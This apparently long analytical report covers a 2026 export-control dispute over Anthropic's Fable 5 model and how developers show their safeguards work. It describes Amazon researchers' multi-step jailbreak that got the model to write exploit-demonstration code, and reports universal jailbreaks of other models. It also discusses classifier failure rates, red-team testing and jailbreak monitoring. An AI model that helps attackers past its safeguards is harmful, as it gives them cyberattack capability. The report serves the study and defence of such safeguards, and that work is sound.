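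Another official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA, and that officials then felt they had "proof". A different official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The officials did not describe how the testers worked or what they found. The House members who wrote to Commerce on June 18, two from each party, also asked for its technical evaluations, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

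Kessler's testimony leaves open when the evaluation took place, and neither answer helps the government much. If CAISI had judged Fable 5 too risky to distribute before June 9, it is hard to understand why officials let the launch go ahead. If the evaluation followed Jassy's warning, the testers had about a day. That is enough time to reproduce a bypass that someone else has documented, but probably not to find out how much the bypass adds to what an attacker could already do with other models, which was the point Anthropic disputed.

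### Why everyone lost access

In his letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic served foreign nationals without a licence, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. In theory, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans.

Anthropic had no effective means of verifying its users' nationality, Herrera and Nolan report, and by its own count it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule, as Commerce applied it, extended the order to foreigners inside the United States. Checking that many passports would have taken far longer than an evening. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models remained available.

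Lutnick's response suggests that Anthropic was not reading the order too strictly. According to a US official cited by Axios, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The account comes from a single anonymous source, though one on the government's side with no obvious reason to invent it. Lutnick's reply also fits badly with the letter's stated concern about foreign military intelligence. If he wanted the models offline for everybody, the restriction on foreigners was a way to achieve that.

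Using export law also had drawbacks for the government. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the law "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it shut out allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

### The choices open to a company

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had **voluntarily paused access** or fixed the flaw. Nobody can test this claim, and it comes from the side that had to justify the order. The telecom dispute gives it some support, since Anthropic cut off access then and no controls followed. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume, at least formally, and doesn't need a licence to restore its own product.

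The main difficulty is that nobody seems to have told Anthropic how long a pause would last. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 fixed and back in general release as soon as possible. But on the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in the next few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing the model. A company would do better to offer a pause of fixed length, say 48 hours, in return for the evidence and a meeting between the two sides' engineers. Anthropic would then have lost two days of sales instead of the almost three weeks it lost under the order.

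**Restricting some functions** would have kept most customers online. If officials worry that a model helps people find security flaws, the company can temporarily block requests to look for flaws in code, or accept them only from vetted customers. This suits a narrow bypass well, and the demand as Sacks describes it, to fix the issue or withdraw the model, seems to allow it. Neither Politico nor Axios reports that anyone proposed it on June 12. Its weakness is that defenders make the same requests as attackers, and users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much. Officials who had just heard that one set of safeguards had failed might also have doubted a second set built in an afternoon.

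**Asking for the evidence in writing** is reasonable whatever else the company does. Engineers can't repair a flaw that officials have only described by phone. A written account lets the company check that everyone is talking about the same flaw, and gives its lawyers a record to use later. But agencies may be unable to send classified findings by ordinary email, and a company that keeps its product running while it waits will look as if it is stalling. Anthropic asked for information without offering anything in the meantime, which seems to be a large part of why officials took the request as a refusal.

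**Contesting the finding** while continuing to serve customers is roughly what Anthropic did until the letter came. Its best argument was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That would limit the standard to the most capable models, but the problem would remain because other developers would soon reach that level, and their safeguards would also be vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

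There is also a principled argument for resisting. If a company withdraws a product whenever officials call, the government can get any of its products withdrawn just by calling, and a competitor can prompt a call by reporting a jailbreak. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the outcome was "a de-facto licensing regime" anyway, because companies would no longer defy the White House.

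Anthropic was probably right that narrow jailbreaks can't be grounds for a recall. But that argument was about the rule for future releases, and officials wanted to know what the company would do before the weekend. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for two days and kept disputing the finding. Once Lutnick had said the letter was coming, the company had little left to gain by keeping the model up, since it could expect to lose the model that evening anyway.

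## Sending technical staff to Washington

Amodei spent the afternoon of June 12 telling officials by phone that the bypass was narrow, but he did not convince them. By Sunday, June 14, three of Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. Engineers and researchers handled much of the company's communication with officials from then until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

### Why engineers go

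An engineer at the meeting can answer technical questions on the spot that an executive on the phone can't. Suppose an official asks whether a request that Fable 5 blocks would get through if the user split it into three innocent-looking ones. A chief executive would have to promise an answer by the next day, but an engineer can open a laptop and let the official try it. If the trick works, she can say whether the repair means changing a setting or retraining a classifier, and she knows which colleague to call. She also hears the testers' objections directly instead of through lawyers and lobbyists.

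The June dispute suited this approach because the government's demand sounded simpler than it was. Ayham Boucher, who directs AI strategy at Cornell University, said that stopping jailbreaks is "not like patching a normal software bug", according to *Anthropic holds talks with US in bid to lift curbs* (2026), a Bloomberg story in China Daily. An engineer can fix many bugs by correcting a faulty piece of code, but a safeguard has to sort an endless variety of requests into safe and dangerous ones. It will always get some wrong, so somebody has to decide how many mistakes of each kind to tolerate.

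Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to patch every jailbreak before release (Miami Herald, *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*). If a chief executive says this is impossible, it sounds like an excuse. An engineer has a better chance of showing why it is true and finding out what officials would accept instead.

Sending technical staff has risks. An engineer who answers on the spot may guess wrong or admit to a weakness that the company's lawyers would have described more carefully. Engineers also usually can't agree to terms, so someone who can must be available.

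### The delegation of June 14

Anthropic's technical staff were already talking to officials by video on Friday, June 12, the day of the order, according to *Anthropic staff to meet White House officials next week, Axios reports* (Rajan, 2026). On Saturday, Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, took over the calls with the most senior officials. Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross spoke for the government, according to Quartz (2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. Trump had picked Lutnick to coordinate the administration's side.

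Several such calls over the weekend lasted for hours, according to *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a reposted Politico story. Anthropic then hurried to send research and safeguards experts to Washington. They had arrived by Sunday, Fortune (2026) reported, less than two days after the company received Lutnick's letter.

The delegation was well chosen, and its members were there to discuss the technology rather than export law. Logan Graham, who leads the team that evaluates Anthropic's models for risks, could tell officials what the model was capable of. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, could explain the safeguards that limited the public's access to those capabilities. Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher, could discuss with the government's own security researchers how an attacker would try to get past those safeguards.

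On Monday, June 15, they met officials at the Commerce Department. Politico named Chris Fall, who then ran CAISI, among the staff leading the talks. A source told Reuters that Cairncross also joined, although it was a working-level meeting. Bloomberg could not determine that day who had attended for the government, so the list may be incomplete.

The meeting produced no agreement. *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (AFP, in Citizen Digital, 2026) cites a person close to the talks who said afterwards that the two sides were not yet discussing how to lift the restrictions. A senior White House official told Politico that a resolution would probably take more than a few days but could come quickly, adding, "That's up to Anthropic." The company had already softened its tone. It publicly criticised the order on Friday, but on Monday its spokesperson talked about the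 "shared goal" of protecting American infrastructure.

Officials had planned two more meetings for the delegation, one with the CIA and one with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. According to Axios, the meetings were meant to cover how Anthropic would adhere to the June 2 executive order. This was an odd subject, since the order's review scheme was voluntary and officials had not yet designed it. Kratsios' office took part in the technical talks, as did the NSA and Sam Corcos, Treasury's chief information officer. The CIA is not on the list of participants that Axios published after the dispute ended, so its meeting may have dealt with something else or never taken place.

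Lutnick and Bessent left for the G7 summit in France that week. Fall and Cairncross stayed and kept holding technical meetings, Axios reported. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that its technical staff had met officials virtually every day since Friday, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes a similar source saying the same. Meanwhile, American Bazaar relayed complaints from officials that the company had not engaged seriously. Both accounts can be right, because a company can meet officials every day and spend each meeting saying that the problem is minor.

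### The repair that officials turned down

That seems to be roughly how the talks began. A US official told Axios that Anthropic sent its engineers to prove it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. The agency heads then approved the result one after another.

The approvals were slow. Lutnick let a limited set of trusted users have Mythos 5 back on Friday, June 26. A day later, the Pentagon and the NSA had still not agreed to Fable 5's return, although other agencies had decided it was safe, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). One source told Axios that Washington held scores of meetings and brought in far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical issue. For the delegation, this presumably meant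 giving much the same explanation many times to people with different worries, such as Treasury officials concerned about banks and NSA staff concerned about what a foreign intelligence service could do with the model.

The order made the repair harder because Anthropic's foreign employees could not help test new safeguards on the system unless Commerce made an exception. The company had to satisfy the government's testers with only part of its staff.

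The story of the rejected repair comes from one official, who had an interest in showing that government testers had made the product safer. In Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked closely with the government to train a better classifier, and no version failed. But *Redeploying Fable 5* also maintains that the Amazon technique had exposed only routine defensive work. A company that believed this would naturally start with a small repair, so the official's version is fairly plausible.

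The engineers came to persuade the government that the matter was closed. If the account is right, they failed, but they learned what was still wrong with the repair from the people who would make the decision.

### Amodei, Brown and the complaints about communication

Officials complained about how Anthropic talked to them at least as much as about the bypass. "It's like they just speak in different languages," a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios. The source said the company had not appreciated the two sides' ideological differences. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. Sacks said Anthropic, which had always put safety first, had this time put "the continued offering of the consumer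 model" ahead of it.

Some of the complaints were purely political. After the models went offline, Anthropic published a post that played down Amazon's finding, and it enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA whom Trump had fired, then publicly praised that expert. None of this had any bearing on whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, but it mattered to the people deciding whether to believe the company.

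Anthropic could reasonably have complained too. The source who spoke of different languages told Axios that, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Engineers can't measure whether a cabinet secretary feels secure the way they can measure how often a classifier fails, so a company held to that standard can't know when it has done enough.

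On June 24, Wired reported a simpler explanation, that officials disliked Amodei and the talks improved when he left them. Pearl (2026) summarised the story in *Anthropic's White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track*. Wired's sources said Amodei was hard to deal with and did not listen well. "Tom Brown is not being a weirdo like Dario and can actually engage," said an anonymous person involved in the calls.

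A source who spoke to Axios rejected this account, saying that Amodei never stepped aside for a replacement. The source said Brown and Heck became more involved because the discussions became more technical. Brown could go through in detail with government specialists how the models behave when someone tries to make them misbehave.

The dates favour a mixture of the two. Brown was on the phone to Lutnick and Cairncross by Saturday, June 13, the day after Amodei's three unsuccessful calls. If Brown was replacing Amodei, the change happened almost at once, but Monday's meeting still ended without progress. Amodei still had lunch with Trump and other leaders at the G7 on June 17, and in September the president gave him a private dinner, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei seems to have given up the daily negotiation but kept the relationship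 with the president.

Brown's technical knowledge was probably only part of his appeal. His job is to secure computing power, and Orr and Carlini presumably knew Fable 5's safeguards better than he did. But he could follow a government specialist's objection and, as a founder, could probably also commit the company to acting on it. Amodei had that authority too, but officials remembered that he had opened by telling them they were overreacting.

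Brown was also willing to be agreeable about politics. Lutnick introduced him at a G20 meeting of ministers on September 2, and Brown said he "really" loved a post in which Trump had praised data centres, according to Axios' *Lutnick*. That agreeableness may have mattered as much as his ability to explain a classifier.

The drawback of changing the negotiator is that officials learn they can get someone replaced by complaining loudly enough, and next time they may complain about someone who is right. Anthropic has since spread the work more widely. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that the company appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer in August. Its standing in Washington should therefore depend less on whether officials get along with Amodei.

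### Other ways of placing people

The June delegation was an emergency measure. A company can connect its staff with officials in several other ways, most of which work better if they start before anything has gone wrong.

A meeting between senior leaders takes the least effort. On April 17, Anthropic's Dario Amodei met White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and a Trump adviser said the dispute had gone up to Wiles so that she could "hear Dario out". Both sides tried to keep the dispute separate from other matters. The White House called the conversation "productive and constructive".

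The meeting with Wiles does seem to have led to closer work with the government. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked closely with the government for the past ten weeks, a period that starts just after the meeting. Only someone at her level can get reluctant departments to talk to a company that the Pentagon has blacklisted. But an hour with a chief of staff doesn't resolve any questions about a classifier, and the goodwill it creates is fragile. Eight weeks after the meeting, Wiles and Bessent both attended the morning meeting that preceded the export order.

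A visiting delegation can deal with the technical question and costs little in flights and hotel rooms, but it takes away the company's best people when they are most needed at home. Anthropic had moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number working on safeguards, so it probably had few to spare. The visit also comes after the harm has begun. Anthropic continued to go without sales of Fable 5 every day that the delegation was in Washington.

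On June 30, Anthropic promised a more regular arrangement for models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It said it would give government partners early access to these models and assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators during testing. Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify.

This help saves the testers time. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test was set up badly, and an engineer who knows the system can often tell which within minutes. The company hears about problems while they are still easy to fix. It also gets to know the officials, which might have helped a lot on June 12. Officials with a question about a jailbreak could have called an engineer they had worked with the week before, instead of trying to track down the chief executive. But the company has to spare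 skilled people in the last weeks before a launch, when everyone is busiest, and an engineer who sits beside the testers may influence their conclusions.

Anthropic also said it would set up dedicated teams to work on priorities it shares with the government. These teams stay in place after a review ends, which provides useful continuity because officials change so often. Fall, who led the technical talks for CAISI, resigned after a few months in the job. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was already planning to leave in June. After enough departures, the company's engineers may be the only people who remember why both sides accepted a particular safeguard. The drawbacks are that the teams are a permanent expense and that the government gets a say in how some of the company's scarce researchers spend their time. Anthropic can afford such teams, but a laboratory with forty employees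 probably can't.

The closest arrangement would be for engineers with security clearances to work inside an agency. The NSA's tests are classified under the June 2 order, so an engineer without a clearance can learn about a failed test only what the agency is free to tell her. With a clearance, she could examine the finding and point out, for instance, that an older model produces the same result.

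An engineer with a security clearance could not repeat the classified material she had seen to colleagues without clearances, who would have to retrain the classifier. Bringing objections back to the company is a main reason to send an engineer. Clearances also take a long time to obtain and are generally open only to citizens, which excludes many of the people who build these systems. The arrangement would not help much with repairs unless the company had cleared staff both at the agency and in its own offices.

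For most developers, placing staff alongside the evaluators before a release is probably the best value. It costs less than a permanent team and gives officials someone they already know to call if an urgent concern arises later.

### Whether the engineers changed the outcome

On June 15 the two sides were not even discussing an end to the restrictions, and fifteen days later Commerce lifted them. The engineers in Washington may not have brought this about, because several other things were going on during those two weeks and some of them might have ended the dispute anyway.

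The summit is the most obvious alternative explanation. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) describes a working lunch on June 17 that Trump had with Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google's Demis Hassabis and several world leaders. Two days later, Axios (2026) published an interview in which Trump said he no longer considered the company dangerous to the country, though he might have "a week ago". He had left the summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart". He also praised the company for responding very quickly, and said that people go to prison for ignoring such orders.

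Trump attributed this change, which took only a week, to Amodei's manners and Anthropic's obedience. He did not mention engineers. But the controls stayed in place for another eleven days after the interview appeared. If the president's good opinion had been enough, Commerce could have lifted them that weekend. Instead, the agencies kept testing, and as of June 27 the Pentagon and the NSA had still not agreed to lift the controls. This is decent evidence that the technical work mattered, at least to the people who had to sign off.

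Some of the delay may have come from the government's need to secure its own systems rather than from concerns about Anthropic's safeguards. On the night of the order, an official had said that Fable 5 must stay locked down until that work was done, perhaps for a few weeks. The controls lasted eighteen days. If officials were mainly waiting for their own departments to finish patching, the delegation gave both sides useful work in the meantime but did not end the controls any sooner.

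The administration also had its own reasons to want the models back. Developers' automated work had stopped mid-task, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Allied governments were asking whether they could depend on American AI if Washington could turn it off overnight. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the episode "a huge wake-up call" for the industry. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed a letter asking for the controls to end. Trump told Axios that he did not want to shut Anthropic down because the United States was beating China "by a lot", and an order that sent American customers to Chinese models was hard to reconcile with staying ahead of China.

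OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with the government over GPT-5.6 at the same time, without knowing what Anthropic was saying in its own talks, a source told Axios. OpenAI had not called any official's finding minor, and it faced no export order. It began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, and waited until July 8 for general release. Although the two companies were on very different terms with the administration, both spent weeks in technical talks and got a restricted release before a full one. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that the pace depended more on how fast the agencies could work than on whether officials liked the people they were dealing with.

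It is even harder to say what Anthropic gained by being there in person, because its staff had been meeting officials by video from the first day. Some of the benefit was probably symbolic. Officials had complained that the company wasn't taking them seriously, and three senior people giving up their weekend to fly across the country was fairly convincing evidence that it was. Reviewing a model's behaviour line by line is also easier in person, especially when some participants can't discuss their findings over an ordinary video link.

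The engineers most likely helped by speeding up the repair. When Anthropic's first changes failed, its staff could hear why directly from the testers and start again. Each such round might have taken a week through letters and lawyers. The new safeguards still had to satisfy CAISI and the NSA, however well the engineers got along with the testers.

Lutnick's own explanations also suggest this. In his letter of June 26, he credited Anthropic with working with the government to address the risks and noted that it had committed to further cooperation on standards and releases. When Axios asked him on September 1 whether he trusted Amodei, the chief executive, he answered about the company instead: "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked."

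## Showing that a model's safeguards work

Before Fable 5 could return to the market, Anthropic had to satisfy CAISI and the NSA that its safeguards were good enough. A company in this position tries to show that the finding gives attackers nothing new, that the bypass is narrow, that the fix works, and that monitoring will catch whatever still gets through. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a new classifier might stop Amazon's technique every time and still miss a slightly different one.

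No company can show that its model is immune to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, CAISI's parent body, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A company therefore has to base its case on how hard it is to find the prompts that get through and how much the answers would help an attacker.

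### What Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. According to her account in CyberScoop, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus open-source code with known security flaws and asked the models to review it. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers then used a manual process with several steps to get it to write scripts that could test a patch for a flaw.

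In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic describes the result slightly differently, saying that the model identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The two accounts may well describe the same code. A common way to test a patch is to run the attack against the repaired program and check that it fails. Moussouris considered the scripts ordinary defensive work, but an official could see them as a working attack. Reading the code more closely would not settle the disagreement, so the argument moved to whether attackers could already have got the code elsewhere.

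### Whether attackers gained anything new

The best evidence on this point comes from comparing the bypassed model with models that anyone can already use. Testers give them all the same code and count how often each one finds flaws. If the weaker models do just as well, the bypass has given attackers nothing new. The company's claim is wrong if the bypassed model finds flaws that the others miss, or finds the same ones far more reliably.

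Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and other less capable models could identify the same flaws. Producing the exploit demonstration was even easier, and all eight models that Anthropic listed could do it: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so an attacker who wanted this particular code didn't need Fable 5.

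This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, although the company reports only what the models "could" do, not how often they did it. A model that succeeds once in forty runs can do the task, but it is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it dealt with the other models' safeguards. If some of those models refused until the testers found a workaround, their help was not freely available either.

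Amazon's choice of code matters more. It used code with known flaws, which is a fairly easy test, so it is not very surprising that several models passed. Officials also had to consider code that Amazon had not tried. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass also worked on harder code, Fable 5 might find flaws that Haiku 4.5 would miss, and a comparison on easy code would not reveal this difference.

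Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Fox Business had reported, from the government's side, that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. To find out which is right, testers could collect flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then count how many of them Fable 5 finds when the bypass is used. A count near zero would support Anthropic's claim, and a high count would refute it. *Redeploying Fable 5* contains no such result. Government testers may have run this test, but they have not published it.

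### Narrow bypasses and the safety margin

To show that a bypass is narrow, testers try the same technique on many other tasks that the safeguards are supposed to block. If it also unlocks tasks that are mostly unrelated to the original one, the bypass isn't narrow. Testers can never try everything, so the strength of a claim of narrowness depends on how thoroughly they tested it.

Anthropic's claim also depends on how it set its classifiers. In the first days of July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

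- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and asking about historical flaws.

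Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block every request in the top two groups and none in the last. Many low-risk requests should get through, because defenders must find flaws before they can fix them.

A classifier can't sort requests this neatly, because it has only the conversation to go on, and a penetration tester and an attacker may type the same words. Anthropic chose a strict standard for how safe a request must look to pass, so it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

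Suppose a student asks Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in a login page she wrote for a class. An older model could help her, and her request is almost certainly innocent. Fable 5 may still refuse because the request looks too much like one from someone trying to break into a real site.

Anthropic uses the margin to grade jailbreaks. It calls a jailbreak minor if it gets the model to answer only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. It treats narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones as more serious because they elicit clearly dangerous behaviour. As of June 30, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. By that assessment, Amazon's researchers had obtained an answer that the classifier blocked only as a precaution.

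This argument is coherent, but officials could not easily check it. Getting past the margin looks the same as getting past the real barrier, because in both cases the model refuses and then helps when the person tries something else. An official can tell the two apart only by knowing where the company had drawn the line before anyone crossed it. Anthropic published its detailed list after the dispute was over. Unless it had shown officials something similar in private, they had to take its word that a request its own product refused was harmless. A company with a wide margin should probably give testers the list before launch, especially since people have more refusals to get around when a model refuses more requests.

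Some evidence also suggests that Fable 5's safeguards had more serious weaknesses at some stage. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the model's own documentation as recording that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated work within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic may have fixed the weakness before the launch. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders had only ever reached the margin, unless the British result was minor too or Anthropic was counting only what people found after release.

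Anthropic did better in later tests. In July the safety nonprofit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI could not reliably jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each.

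That result needs some caution, because teams have different skills and try different things, so a model can pass one team's test and fail another's. Less than a week later, Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Whether the new classifier works

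A fix is convincing if it stops the reported technique across many attempts, stops variants that the developer did not train on, and rarely interferes with ordinary use. Someone other than the developer should get the same result. If a small change to the technique defeated the new safeguard, that would show that the developer had blocked the reported example without fixing the underlying weakness.

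Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and found that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of attempts, how much they differed, or how well the classifier blocked variants of the technique.

As a hypothetical example, not based on any test of Fable 5, if a classifier has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore about 63%.

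A related calculation shows how many trials a company needs. If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no more than about 1%. This is because a classifier that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

| Share of tries blocked | Chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds | Trials without a failure needed to support that rate at 95% confidence |
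|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 63% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 10% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 1% | about 30,000 |

Real tries are not independent. Someone who sends the same prompt a hundred times will mostly get the same refusal, so the true chance of success could be far below 63%. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the chance, but also leaves a trail of blocked requests that the company can notice. An official can learn from the arithmetic that "over 99%" covers a wide range. Classifiers that block 99.1% and 99.99% of tries both fit the description, but the first lets through ninety times as many.

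Independent figures exist for some newer models, but they concern a different danger. In November, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security firm Gray Swan put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance would give an attacker about a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, whereas Anthropic's figure concerns a single technique that the company had already studied, which is much easier to block.

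Even a very large test covers only the attacks that people thought to try. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak of its newest defences in 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours. By the calculation above, that would put the success rate below about 1.5 in 100,000, as long as later attacks resembled the earlier ones. But in February the UK institute developed a stronger method of attacking closed models, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS does not report a matching test against Anthropic's January defences, but a company that had relied on the January figure would have had to redo its assessment.

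Developers partly make up for this by using several safeguards at once. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes how developers test these safeguards. They test each one alone to find weak ones, and test them together to see whether one makes up for another's mistakes. If a classifier missed 1% of attacks and the model itself refused 90% of those, only one attack in a thousand would succeed. This again assumes the two fail independently, but a prompt that looks innocent enough to get past the classifier may well get past the model too.

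### The price of more false alarms

A classifier's block rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every request would stop every jailbreak. Some outside evaluators now measure both. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one, but it has not said how much more often. Because attackers are rare, even a small error rate can block many more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 100 out of a million requests come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 from innocent users. If the company widens the margin until the classifier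 catches all 100 but wrongly blocks 3% of the rest, it stops one more request from an attacker and about 20,000 more from innocent users.

Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Resilient Cyber reports that using Fable 5 to look for academic papers on jailbreaks triggered the safeguards. In response to the complaints, Anthropic said it would try in the coming weeks to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

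When the new classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse. If it does answer, and if Anthropic's comparison is right, someone using Amazon's technique after July 1 gets much the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier therefore protects the public mainly if Anthropic is wrong and Fable 5 could have done more than the weaker Opus 4.8. Officials who doubted the comparison had a good reason to insist on the classifier, and Anthropic presumably accepted it to get the product back.

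### Catching what gets through

Since some attacks will succeed, a company also has to show that it will notice them and respond quickly. The most useful evidence would be a drill in which a red team uses a new jailbreak on the live product without warning the monitoring staff, and the company measures how long detection and repair each take. A company can't claim to catch and fix problems quickly if misuse goes on for weeks before anyone sees it, or if outsiders keep discovering it first.

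Anthropic has offered similar evidence before. Its 2025 safeguards report had separate sections on human red-teaming, automated tests and how well the company's rapid response to jailbreaks worked. It also listed offline monitoring, in which the company searches past conversations for patterns of misuse.

For Fable 5, Anthropic promised that a team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It said it would start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and would notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this programme unusually open. Anybody can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell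 other developers whose models have the same weakness. Researchers are not paid, though, and Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks is much more restrictive.

Some companies offer far less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the developer of Grok a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. An official deciding whether to tolerate a minor jailbreak has good reason to ask how the company handled the previous one.

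However, a staffed inbox only catches jailbreaks that people report, which criminals don't do. To find those jailbreaks, Anthropic depends on offline monitoring, but it has not published detection times or miss rates for the Fable 5 case. The June dispute is not very encouraging about the speed of repairs either. Nineteen days passed between Amazon's warning to Treasury and the end of the controls, though much of that time was spent on negotiation and government testing. Anthropic has not said when the final classifier was ready.

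### What CAISI and the NSA concluded

CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first repair, but the US official who told Axios about the rejection did not say why. The repair may have failed against variants of Amazon's technique, or the agencies may have wanted the classifier to block more. The difference matters to other developers because only a failure against those variants would show that the repair was technically weak.

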